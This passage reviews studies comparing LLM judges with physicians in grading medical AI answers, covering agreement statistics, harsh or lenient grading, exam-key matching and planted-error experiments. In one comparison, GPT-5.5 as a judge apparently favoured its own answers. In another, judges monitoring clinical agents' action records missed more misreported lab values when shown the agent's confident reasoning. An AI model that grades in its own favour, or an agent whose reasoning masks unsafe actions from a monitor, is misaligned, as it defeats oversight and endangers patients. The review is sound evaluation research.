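The choice of which version of κ to use can change the figure a good deal. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rated the potential harm of 114 medical recommendations on a five-step scale from none to death, and gave the same rating to 78.1% of them. Ordinary κ was 0.716, κ with disagreements weighted by their distance was 0.805, and quadratic κ was 0.881. A quadratic κ of 0.80 on the Landmark cases is therefore weaker evidence of agreement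 than an ordinary κ of 0.80 would be.

The best judges look a little worse by κ than by percentage agreement. Their κ is lower than the physicians' on four of the five tasks, all but the emergency cases. The gap is only 0.02 or 0.03 on three of those tasks, but it is 0.12 on the Landmark cases, where Gemini and the physicians had almost the same percentage agreement. One likely explanation is that physicians often differed by slightly more than the tolerance but seldom by much, while Gemini made some larger errors.

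### Harsh and lenient judges

Two judges can apply the same rubric with different severity. On the Landmark cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74% of the available points, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%.

A gap of 15 percentage points on a 19-point scale is about 2.9 points, well outside the tolerance of 1.9. A judge that scored every response 2.9 points lower than the physicians did would have an agreement of zero, even if it ranked the responses exactly as they did. The poor results for GPT-5 (30%) and Claude (28%) may therefore come largely from harsher scoring rather than from ranking the responses differently. MedHELM's method would have hidden such a difference, because it rescales every grader to the same average.

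Gemma-3-12B's results on the management cases suggest something similar. It agreed with physicians on only 17% of case totals, although its κ on the individual questions was 0.60. Consistent severity or leniency on individual questions adds up in the case total, while random errors tend to cancel out.

The same judge can be harsher than physicians on one task and more lenient on another. Claude was far harsher on the NEJM conferences (71% against 88%) but more lenient on the emergency cases (82% against 78%), although both tasks use the Bond scale. Gemini was harsher on the NEJM conferences (77% against 88%) and more lenient on NEJM Healer (91% against 86%). A developer could use a small sample of physicians' scores to correct a judge that was always harsh by the same amount, but with these judges a correction worked out on one task could make the scores worse on another.

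Averaging several judges' scores helps only if their errors offset each other. All three large models graded the NEJM conferences too harshly, and their average score agreed with physicians 83% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5 alone. On the Landmark cases, the average agreed 44% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because the other two models' harsh scores outweighed Gemini's more accurate ones. Buckley and colleagues had more success fine-tuning a single model on physicians' scores.

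### One criterion at a time

A judge's overall agreement can hide large differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) looked at criteria separately in a study of second opinions on published NEJM cases. For each case, LLMs acting as different specialists drafted opinions and combined them into a joint report. Six physicians rated material from 110 cases on a 0-to-3 scale, where 1 means a major deficiency and 2 means mostly adequate.

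The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. An automated search tried many short instructions for each criterion on 80 of the cases, and the team tested the selected instructions on the other 30. The average error fell from 0.86 points with no extra instructions to 0.78, a modest gain. Errors on the test cases varied widely:

| Criterion | Average error in points (scale 0–3) |
|---|---|
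| Choice of specialists | 0.33 |
| Management plan | 0.50 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.63 |
| Use of the case data | 0.67 |
| Setting priorities among problems | 0.70 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 |

An error of 1.67 is large for this scale, since a grader that always answered 1.5 would never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. The published errors include a penalty, presumably for replies without a usable score, which may explain part of the figure. Safety, arguably the criterion that matters most to patients, had the second-largest error.

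These numbers are rough because the published averages and their spread are consistent with samples of only about three to nine physician ratings per criterion, so the order of neighboring criteria means little. The study also compares the judge with individual physicians without reporting how far the physicians differed from one another. Some of the judge's apparent error on safety may be ordinary disagreement among physicians, since those in the study by Bologna and colleagues agreed poorly about how well answers communicated risks.

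The judge's uneven errors limit what the benchmark can show about the models it tests. Bokov and colleagues used the judge to grade 3,040 new reports. It gave the top score for coherence to 90.4% of them, but 62.8% of its numeric scores for the final conclusion were 0 or 1. The team interprets this as a sign that models reason well but have trouble reaching a sound conclusion. However, the judge's error on that criterion was 1.67 points, so the low scores could just as easily be due to the judge.

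Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, which compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury improved agreement only a little. The two studies are a good reason to check an automated grader on each criterion before trusting its total score.

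### Exam questions with an answer key

Grading should be easier when the grader has the correct answer and only has to mark a response right or wrong. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) tested this with questions from Poland's final medical exam and its specialist exams. The study removed the multiple-choice options, collected free-text answers from four models and had six medical experts mark them correct or incorrect. The experts and the automated judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both saw the official answer.

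After the team discarded unclear questions and the work of one outlying expert, 743 answers remained. The judge's κ with the experts was 0.649. The published totals are detailed enough to reconstruct, to within rounding, how the verdicts were distributed:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 187 | 33 | 220 |
| Experts reject | 83 | 440 | 523 |
| Total | 270 | 473 | 743 |

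Raw agreement is about 84%, but the experts rejected 83 of the 270 answers that the judge passed, or nearly a third. The judge was also too lenient on average, marking 36% of the four models' answers correct, compared with 30% for the experts.

The experts' κ with one another was 0.921, much higher than the judge's, but the comparison is too harsh on the judge. The expert figure comes from only 15 control questions, and the team calculated it after removing the expert who disagreed most with the others. A single expert graded each of the 743 answers, so any mistake by that expert counted against the judge.

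The study is most useful for its explanation of the disagreements. A senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven other LLM judges. Three dropped out because the official answer was itself out of date. Two patterns stood out in the remaining 71:

- In 14 cases, the answer contained what the key asked for, along with unnecessary extra material that was wrong. The experts rejected all 14, and the judges passed them.
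- In 20 cases, the answer fitted a reasonable reading of the question that the key did not anticipate, usually because removing the options had made the question ambiguous. The experts accepted 19 of them, and the judges rejected those 19.

Both patterns suggest that the judges mainly checked whether an answer matched the official one. They also tended to overlook invented medical terms, which appeared in 14 answers. The experts rejected 12 of those answers.

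The finding about extra material is firmer than the one about alternative readings. When Lasik and colleagues left out the outlying expert's verdicts, all 14 cases involving extra material remained, but the number of valid alternative readings dropped from 20 to 7. Errors in extra material are also more dangerous. An answer that names the right disease and then adds a wrong dose would match the key but could still harm a patient.

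### Looking for a single fact

Automated graders do better when they only have to find something in a text. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten LLMs checked whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. The jury's κ with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81 for summaries from a system that used GPT-4o and 0.75 for summaries from one that used DeepSeek R1. A single physician reached 0.67 on the GPT-4o summaries.

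The confidence intervals overlap (0.66 to 0.92 for the jury and 0.49 to 0.83 for the physician), so this doesn't prove that the jury is better. But a formal test found the jury no worse than one physician, within a set margin, and a cheaper jury of three models also passed. The full jury agreed with the physicians much more closely than any of its members did alone. Combining judges worked better here than in GRAND-ROUNDS, perhaps because judges looking for a fact make different mistakes from one another. A vote can correct those mistakes, but not harshness that most of the judges share.

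Lopez and colleagues asked models to choose a final diagnosis in 61 published cases. They used an LLM judge for an even narrower task, identifying which diagnosis each model had chosen, and had clinicians rate how much harm each recommendation could cause. This division seems sensible, because identifying a stated diagnosis takes much less clinical judgment than predicting how a bad recommendation would affect a patient.

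### Which features go with high agreement

None of these studies varied the reference answer, the scale and the type of criterion one at a time. Comparing them can therefore suggest what helps an automated grader, but can't confirm it.

The evidence on reference answers is mixed, but they seem to help only as far as they cover what the grader has to decide. In *MedFactEval*, the verdict depends entirely on whether a given fact is present, and agreement was high. In the Polish study, the official answer determined only part of the verdict, and the judges relied on it too heavily. In *AI Consilium*, the judge saw the correct diagnosis for only one criterion, the final conclusion, and made its largest errors there. That criterion covered much more than the diagnosis, including clarity, use of evidence and proper expression of uncertainty.

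Percentage agreement is higher on short scales, but much of that may come from how agreement is measured. In GRAND-ROUNDS, the two tasks on the Bond scale had the highest percentage agreement between the best judge and physicians (91% and 87%) but the lowest κ (0.77 and 0.65). The one-point tolerance covers much of a short scale, and κ tends to be low when most responses score near the top. The Polish study used the shortest possible scale, correct or incorrect, and its κ was only 0.649.

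Automated graders have agreed with experts somewhat more on factual criteria than on broad judgments, but not consistently. In *AI Consilium*, the judge's error was 0.63 points on factual accuracy and 1.07 on safety. However, rewording the instructions had cut the factual accuracy error by about half, from 1.22 with the better of the two starting versions. The judge also did well on management plans, which require a lot of clinical judgment. How precisely the instructions define a criterion may matter as much as whether it is factual.

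Agreement tracked the narrowness of the question more closely than any of these features. Judges came closest to experts when they looked for one stated fact and did worst when a single score combined several qualities. Splitting a broad grade into narrow questions should therefore help, as it did for the yes-or-no rubrics of Metwally and McDuff. The incorrect extra material in the Polish answers is harder to catch this way. A developer could add the question "Does the answer contain anything false?", but no answer key can list every false statement a model might make, so the grader would have to rely on its own medical knowledge.

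## Studies of questions that clinicians and patients asked

Published cases and exam questions are tidier than most questions people ask in practice. A case report gives the relevant history, and an exam question has an official answer. A physician between appointments may type half a sentence, and a patient may ask several things at once without mentioning their medicines. If automated graders depend on tidy material, they should agree less with experts on real questions.

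Studies of "real" questions differ in how much the questions are edited before anyone grades the answers. Live queries are the least edited, and graders see them as the person typed them. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used messages that surgical patients had sent to an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. Other teams rewrite real queries to protect privacy, as in Real-POCQi, a set of questions that physicians had asked the AI tool OpenEvidence.

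*Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) used real questions about hospital stays that patients had posted on public health forums. The posts came without medical records, so the dataset's creators partly constructed the cases by matching each post by hand with a suitable excerpt from a research database of hospital records.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark, uses real eConsults, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. Three physicians picked 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical importance from a database of 4,356 Stanford eConsults. A case then entered the benchmark only if all its specialist reviewers approved both the case and the recommendations. This rule makes the benchmark's answers more reliable, but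 it removes questions that specialists disagree on, which are probably the hardest to grade.

Invented questions, such as those in HealthBench, imitate what people ask. They are still useful as a comparison, because if automated and expert graders agree poorly on invented questions, the cause can't be that the questions are real.

### Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* compares OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The team sampled questions that US physicians had submitted during one week in June 2026, taking 100 from each of 36 specialties. It left out follow-up questions, questions not in English and anything that might identify a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded each question, with instructions to change only very minor details and keep the meaning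 and difficulty.

The study deliberately sampled questions so that half contained information about a patient. But none of the 20 examples printed with the study describes a patient at any length. One is about what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, and another is about how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in patients with prediabetes.

The graders were 149 practicing physicians in 36 states, who graded answers to questions from their own specialties. For each question, they saw answers from two of the four systems, in random order and without the systems' names. They compared the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability (how easy an answer is to check) and completeness. They used a five-step scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". One hundred physicians saw only the text of the answers,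 and the other 49 also saw the citations. The final set has 620 questions in 30 specialties and 1,156 comparisons. The physicians also made 389 comparisons on 187 questions from HealthBench.

OpenEvidence had a stake in the result because its product was one of the four systems under review. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey, and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. The study had some safeguards. None of its authors worked for the company, the statisticians fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician who ran it did not know which system was which. The questions, answers and ratings are also public.

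The table gives each system's win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) when the judges were physicians who saw only the text.

| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
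| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

Familiarity with OpenEvidence may have widened its lead. Its win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with accounts and 22.6 points among those without. The difference was 14.1 points on the HealthBench questions, which the company had not supplied. OpenEvidence still came first in every case, so neither its users nor the questions the company supplied fully explain its lead.

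Expert verdicts can depend heavily on a study's design. Vishwanath and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) found that general-purpose models did better than specialized tools, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical dimensions. They used questions people had asked a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and 12 physicians at one institution scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers in pairs.

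Physicians in the OpenEvidence study agreed with one another 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the dimension, with agreement defined as ratings no more than one step apart. Two people choosing steps at random would be that close 52% of the time. Quadratic-weighted κ was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. The study generously calls most of these values "moderate to high". Agreement may have been low partly because the answers were often similar in quality. Physicians comparing Claude with Gemini called them equally accurate about 45% of the time.

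### How LLM judges ranked the same systems

The team then had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 judge the same pairs of answers the physicians had compared. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other three systems differently. The study measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, averaged for each judge.

With four systems, τ is a coarse measure. Four systems make six pairs, so without ties τ can take only seven values, from 1 to −1 in steps of one third. Swapping two neighboring systems lowers it from 1 to 0.67. If each published average covers the five dimensions, it summarizes 30 pairs, and the number of pairs that a judge put in the opposite order from the physicians follows from

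mean τ = 1 − (reversed pairs / 15)

| Judge | Mean τ | Reversed pairs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 11 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 18 |

A judge that ranked the systems at random would reverse 15 of the 30 pairs on average, so GPT-5.5, which favored its own answers, did slightly worse than chance. Combining the judges did not help. The agreement about the best system also had exceptions. The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on every dimension, and 15 of the pairs include it. A judge that also ranked it first every time could have reversed at most the other 15. GPT-5.5 and the combined judges each reversed more than 15, so each must have ranked another system above OpenEvidence at least once.

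Some of the reversals are between systems that the physicians barely told apart. On accuracy, Claude's win difference was 0.6 points better than Gemini's, and both had confidence intervals about 15 points wide. In direct comparisons between the two, physicians preferred Gemini slightly more often (28.5% against 26.4%). Swapping these two lowers a judge's τ as much as swapping two systems the physicians clearly told apart. The study also has the least data where the judges disagreed most, because it assigned extra comparisons to OpenEvidence and left only 414 of the 1,156 for the three general-purpose models against one another. A second panel of physicians might also have ranked Claude and Gemini differently. GPT-5.5's last place is much firmer because it came last on all five dimensions by a clear margin.

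The judges' instructions may also have contributed to the gap. The judges gave more extreme win differences than the physicians, which the team describes as overconfidence. But the judges were instructed to use the full scale and to call a tie only when two answers were "genuinely indistinguishable", while the physicians' form offered "about equal". The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and had no graded examples. The results are a fair test of a general-purpose model with a short prompt, but a more carefully prepared judge might do better.

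### Ranking 28 systems on patients' questions

Soni and Demner-Fushman compared 28 systems. Each system answered 100 patient questions in at most 75 words, using an excerpt from a hospital record matched to the question. Three medical students graded each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, whether it used the record correctly and whether it drew on sound general medical knowledge. Their agreement on these criteria was modest, with κ values of 0.35, 0.22 and 0.16. The 28 systems form 378 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair in a ranking changes Kendall's τ by only about 0.005.

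The automated measures in this study were text-similarity scores, not LLM judges. BERTScore, which compared each answer with one that a clinician had written, was the best of them at measuring whether an answer addressed the question. Its ranking of the systems had a τ of 0.56 with the students' ranking, so the two rankings put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order.

An automated score based on similarity to the record can look valid for one quality and rank systems mostly in the wrong order for another. When the team used BLEU to compare answers with the important sentences in the record, τ was −0.39 for how well systems answered the question. Systems whose wording stayed close to the record tended to do worse, probably because many poor answers rephrased the record without addressing what the patient had asked. For correct use of the record, SARI, another word-overlap measure,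 reached a τ of 0.55 to 0.66 when it compared answers with the record.

A clinician who writes 100 reference answers does far less work than a panel that grades 2,800 system answers, so the method could be a practical way to sort many systems. But the systems varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. The students had no independent clinical experience, and practicing physicians might have ranked the systems differently. Soni and Demner-Fushman also found that the automated scores matched human grades better for whole systems than for single answers.

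### Patients' messages about surgery

The Mayo Clinic study has some of the best evidence that a judge can grade individual answers to real questions. The study's assistant answers patients' questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery, using approved educational material. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients at two sites had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help if necessary.

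The physicians and the judge followed the same steps. They first decided whether the message was within the assistant's scope. If it was, they checked whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe. If it wasn't, as with a question about insurance, they checked whether the assistant had properly declined to answer or redirected the patient. The judge also received details of the operation, the guideline passages the assistant had used and a separate clinical knowledge base. The team refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and left it unchanged for the real ones.

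| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

When Collaco and colleagues separated in-scope from out-of-scope messages, the judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of classifications (κ 0.85). Overall, the physicians considered 72.2% of the assistant's responses correct, and the judge 71.1%. Of the 913 responses that the judge passed, only 35 (about 4%) were wrong, compared with nearly a third in the Polish exam study. If physicians had read only the 372 responses that the judge rejected, 29% of the total, they would have found 90% of the faulty ones.

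The judge and the assistant ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and shared some guideline passages, so they might make the same mistakes. Most such mistakes should be among the 35 faulty responses that the judge passed, unless the physicians missed them too. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only one assistant in one health system. Patients also contributed about 11 exchanges each on average, so the exchanges were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the published intervals suggest.

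Collaco and colleagues examined why the judge had rejected 50 responses that the physicians accepted. It rejected 25 as incomplete or not specific enough, for example because the patient had asked about timing and the assistant replied only in general terms. It rejected another 10 for generic or overly cautious advice to seek emergency care. The team did not similarly review the 35 faulty responses that the judge passed, although those matter more for patient safety.

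### Agreeing that something is missing

Completeness was a much bigger problem in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether LLM judges could tell complete answers to health questions from ones that left out something important. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. Each used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question.

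The questions in both datasets were invented. One dataset, MedExpert, has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with answers from five models. Clinicians marked what each answer had omitted and how much harm the omission could do. The team counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission that could do more than mild harm, and 34% of the answers did. The other dataset was a selection of 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

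DeLucia and colleagues measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and, leaving out the checklist results, from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians using these judges would have to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones. With the Mayo Clinic judge, they would have to read only 29%.

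Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, the judge's reasons fully matched theirs only 24.6% of the time. In one example about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against using weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge instead cited missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Judges wrongly rejected complete answers mostly because of gaps that the clinicians considered unimportant. When they wrongly accepted incomplete answers, they had mostly failed to detect the omission at all.

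Adding graded examples to the prompt made the judges stricter but did not consistently make them better at telling the answers apart. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

The HealthBench results are weaker evidence than the MedExpert ones because no clinician judged whether the answers were complete. GPT-4.1 compared each conversation's "ideal" answer with criteria that physicians had written, and the team called the answer complete if it met at least 75% of them. By that standard, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete, so the cut-off may be too strict. The MedExpert labels come from clinicians, but some of the judges' apparent errors may reflect ordinary disagreement among clinicians about omissions. The three judges were also much weaker than the strongest models available in 2026.

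Judges may be fairly good at checking for a listed item and much worse at deciding what belongs on the list. When they received the physicians' own HealthBench criteria as a checklist, their AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. On MedExpert, where a language model had to write the checklist, AUC fell to about 0.5. This comparison can't prove the explanation, because GPT-4.1 had used the same HealthBench criteria to produce the labels. DeLucia and colleagues discounted the HealthBench figures as circular for that reason.

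### Health workers in Rwanda and a panel of 400 physicians

*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (by Williams and colleagues, cited by Bokov and colleagues) used real questions from community health workers in Rwanda, with answers from people and from AI models. The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent to the six clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, and combining judges added only one more criterion. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient.

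The judges did considerably worse on material in Kinyarwanda than on material in English. Benchmarks in English would not reveal this problem, which affects many of the people these systems are meant to serve. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, describes a dataset of 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers that could be used for more such tests. But the clinicians in the judge study were themselves highly inconsistent, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the field may need to rethink what counts as a correct answer.

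A 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* had the largest panel of physicians and used real, de-identified cases from several centers. Bokov and colleagues write that the ratings of the study's more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Collaco and colleagues write that the automated grades pointed in the same direction as the physicians' but missed some of the clinical context. Both descriptions could be accurate if the AI evaluators mostly ranked the answers correctly but scored them too high or too low.

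### Does realism itself widen the gap?

Graders can be expected to agree less on real clinical questions, which often leave out context. Physicians in the HealthBench data disagreed about twice as often when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Real questions also have no official answer, so a grader has less to compare a response with. The low agreement in the OpenEvidence and Rwandan studies fits this explanation.

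In other studies, automated judges did better on real questions than on invented ones, the opposite of what we would expect if realism were the main cause of disagreement with experts. The Mayo Clinic judge graded unedited messages from patients and agreed with physicians 93% of the time, and the best judge in the study by Buckley and colleagues reached 91% on real emergency cases. The judges in the study by DeLucia and colleagues graded answers to invented questions and did little better than guessing.

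The grading task seems to matter more. Li and colleagues collected 13 studies that reported correlations between judges' and experts' scores, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. GPT-4 reached 0.92 when it scored how well information was gathered in a simulated clinical skills exam. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 when it rated counseling responses on five subjective aspects of safety. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, an LLM judge only had to decide whether a diagnosis was correct, and it agreed with a physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count as "pneumonia".

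The OpenEvidence and Mayo Clinic studies differ in almost everything that could affect agreement:

| | OpenEvidence study | Mayo Clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Physicians' queries, reworded | Patients' messages, unedited |
| Decision | Which of two answers is better | Whether one response is acceptable |
| Expert standard | Individual specialists' preferences | Consensus of two or three physicians |
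| Guidance for the judge | Short prompt | Detailed rules, examples and guideline passages |
| Measure | Order of four systems | Classification of each exchange |

Agreement was higher in the study that used unedited questions, but any of the other differences between the studies could explain that. The size of the difference in agreement is also unclear, because one study reports a τ for the order of four systems and the other reports a percentage of matching classifications, which are not on the same scale.

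The OpenEvidence study comes closest to comparing question sources within a single study, because its physicians used the same form to grade real queries and HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was smaller on the HealthBench questions, which suggests that the source of the questions affects how experts rate the systems. The published τ averages aren't separated by source, so they can't show whether the judges' agreement also changed. Even separate figures would compare questions on different topics, so a proper test would vary how realistic a question is while keeping its medical content the same.

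Using real questions may still widen the gap between automated and expert graders indirectly, because the automated judge may have no reference material to help it. The Mayo Clinic team could give its judge approved guidance because its assistant covers a limited set of topics. A general tool such as OpenEvidence receives questions from every specialty, and nobody can prepare a reference answer or checklist for each one in advance.

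## Experiments on what sways an automated grader

In an experiment, researchers change one thing in an answer, such as the dose, and have a grader score both versions. This can show what affected the grade, which comparing agreement studies can't. The grade should change if the difference matters to the patient and stay the same otherwise.

### Planted errors in written answers

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted clinical errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. They used 13 kinds of error, including:

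- a wrong dose, such as 2000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache;
- a missed contraindication, such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient;
- an omission, such as leaving out how to stop an antidepressant safely;
- under-triage, such as telling somebody with chest pain to wait a few hours.

Two models first had to agree that a kind of error could apply to an answer. Another model then added the error without changing the rest of the text. This model was not given the rubric, so it could not target or avoid its criteria. A grader scored the original and altered answers separately against the same rubric.

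Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of their verdicts, they said the error changed the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers, barely above the 68% expected by chance if each said yes 80.3% of the time. Most of the planted errors therefore probably mattered, but the verdicts aren't reliable enough to identify the ones that didn't, and some unchanged scores may have been correct.

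On all three benchmarks, altered answers often received the same score as the originals. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact the error had changed. If a criterion only asks whether the answer recommends paracetamol, a better grader would not solve the problem, because even one that applied the criterion perfectly could give full marks to an overdose.

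Automated graders are particularly weak at handling extra material. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma in which HealthBench scores changed a lot when a sentence was turned into its opposite, but much less when irrelevant material was added. The judges in the Polish exam study likewise passed answers that matched the key and then added something false.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues kept the errors fixed and varied the rubric. They used 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to medical questions, three graders of different sizes, and rubrics that ranged from generic to very specific. With the generic rubric, results depended heavily on the grader, which had to rely on its own medical knowledge. The differences between graders narrowed as the rubrics became more specific.

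In the most specific rubrics, 79% of the criteria concerned particular facts. When the team removed those criteria, the AUC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. These figures imply that the correct answer scored higher in about 77% of pairs before the change and 47% after it, while the share in which the incorrect answer scored higher fell from about 19% to 14%. The AUC therefore fell because the graders more often gave both answers the same score.

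The team tried two remedies. One added criteria for known kinds of error, and the other checked an answer's claims against retrieved medical sources. Both caught some of the errors the rubrics had missed, but both also flagged original answers. Some of those flags may have been justified, since o3's original answers could have contained errors.

### Planted errors in an AI agent's actions

An AI agent that works in a patient's record can make a mistake that never appears in its final answer. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted eight kinds of error in records of the steps agents took on the MedAgentBench benchmark. Six open-weight judges graded 416 faulty records and their correct counterparts. The correct records matter because a judge could catch every error just by flagging every record as unsafe.

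When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them the clinical evidence made them significantly more reliable. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the detection rate for misreported clinical values by 0.18. This may be because a confident account of a wrong lab value makes the value look right.

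MedGemma, Google's medically trained model, did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A combination of LLM judges and a rule-based program with access to the full patient record detected 97% of the planted errors. Fixed rules suit errors like a skipped check because a program can look up whether the test took place.

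### Length, order and style

Physicians prefer longer answers, so an automated grader that also prefers them is not necessarily biased. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, the OpenEvidence study, split its physicians' comparisons by whether a system's answer was the longer or the shorter of the two. The table gives each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

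| | Accuracy, when longer | Accuracy, when shorter | Completeness, when longer | Completeness, when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |

Every system did better when its answer was longer. The LLM judges agreed with the physicians most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. A judge that ignored length might therefore agree with physicians less.

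These comparisons don't prove that the physicians preferred answers for their length alone, because longer answers usually contain more information. To test this, a researcher could pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and have physicians and automated graders grade both versions. If either group scored the padded version higher, that would be an error. The physicians Bologna and colleagues studied may have made this error, since they seemed to credit the models' whole answers for being longer.

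The order of answers can affect a grader only if it sees several at once. *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) is the usual reference for position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. The standard remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. A judge that always chose the first answer would then produce only ties. The OpenEvidence study randomized the order instead. This prevents position bias from favoring any one system on average, but the bias can still distort individual verdicts.

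The effect of style is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues report that LLM judges often confuse surface features with quality, and that fluent medical language doesn't show that a judge understands the medicine. Buckley and colleagues worried that PrecepTron, a grader they had trained on physicians' scores, had learned to give high scores to anything that read like AI writing. To test this directly, they retrained it for the Landmark cases using only answers written by people, compared its scores with those of the standard version, and found no sign of such a shortcut. The result is reassuring, but the Landmark task has only a handful of cases.

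### A German test of bias and abstention

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges favor their own answers and whether they abstain when unsure. The 3,800 questions are German exam-style sentences with one gap, such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Five models filled each gap with a word or short term, which gave 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges, all of whom could see a reference answer, then marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained.

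All ten physicians graded the answers to 200 of the questions. The average κ between pairs of physicians was 0.61. To get a fair standard for the judges, the team also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave 88.3% agreement and a κ of 0.71. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of all ten physicians 87.8% of the time (κ 0.69). The weakest, Gemma 3 4B, had a κ of only 0.33. The best panel of five judges improved on Gemini 3 Flash by just 0.001, even though the team picked the panel using the same 200 questions.

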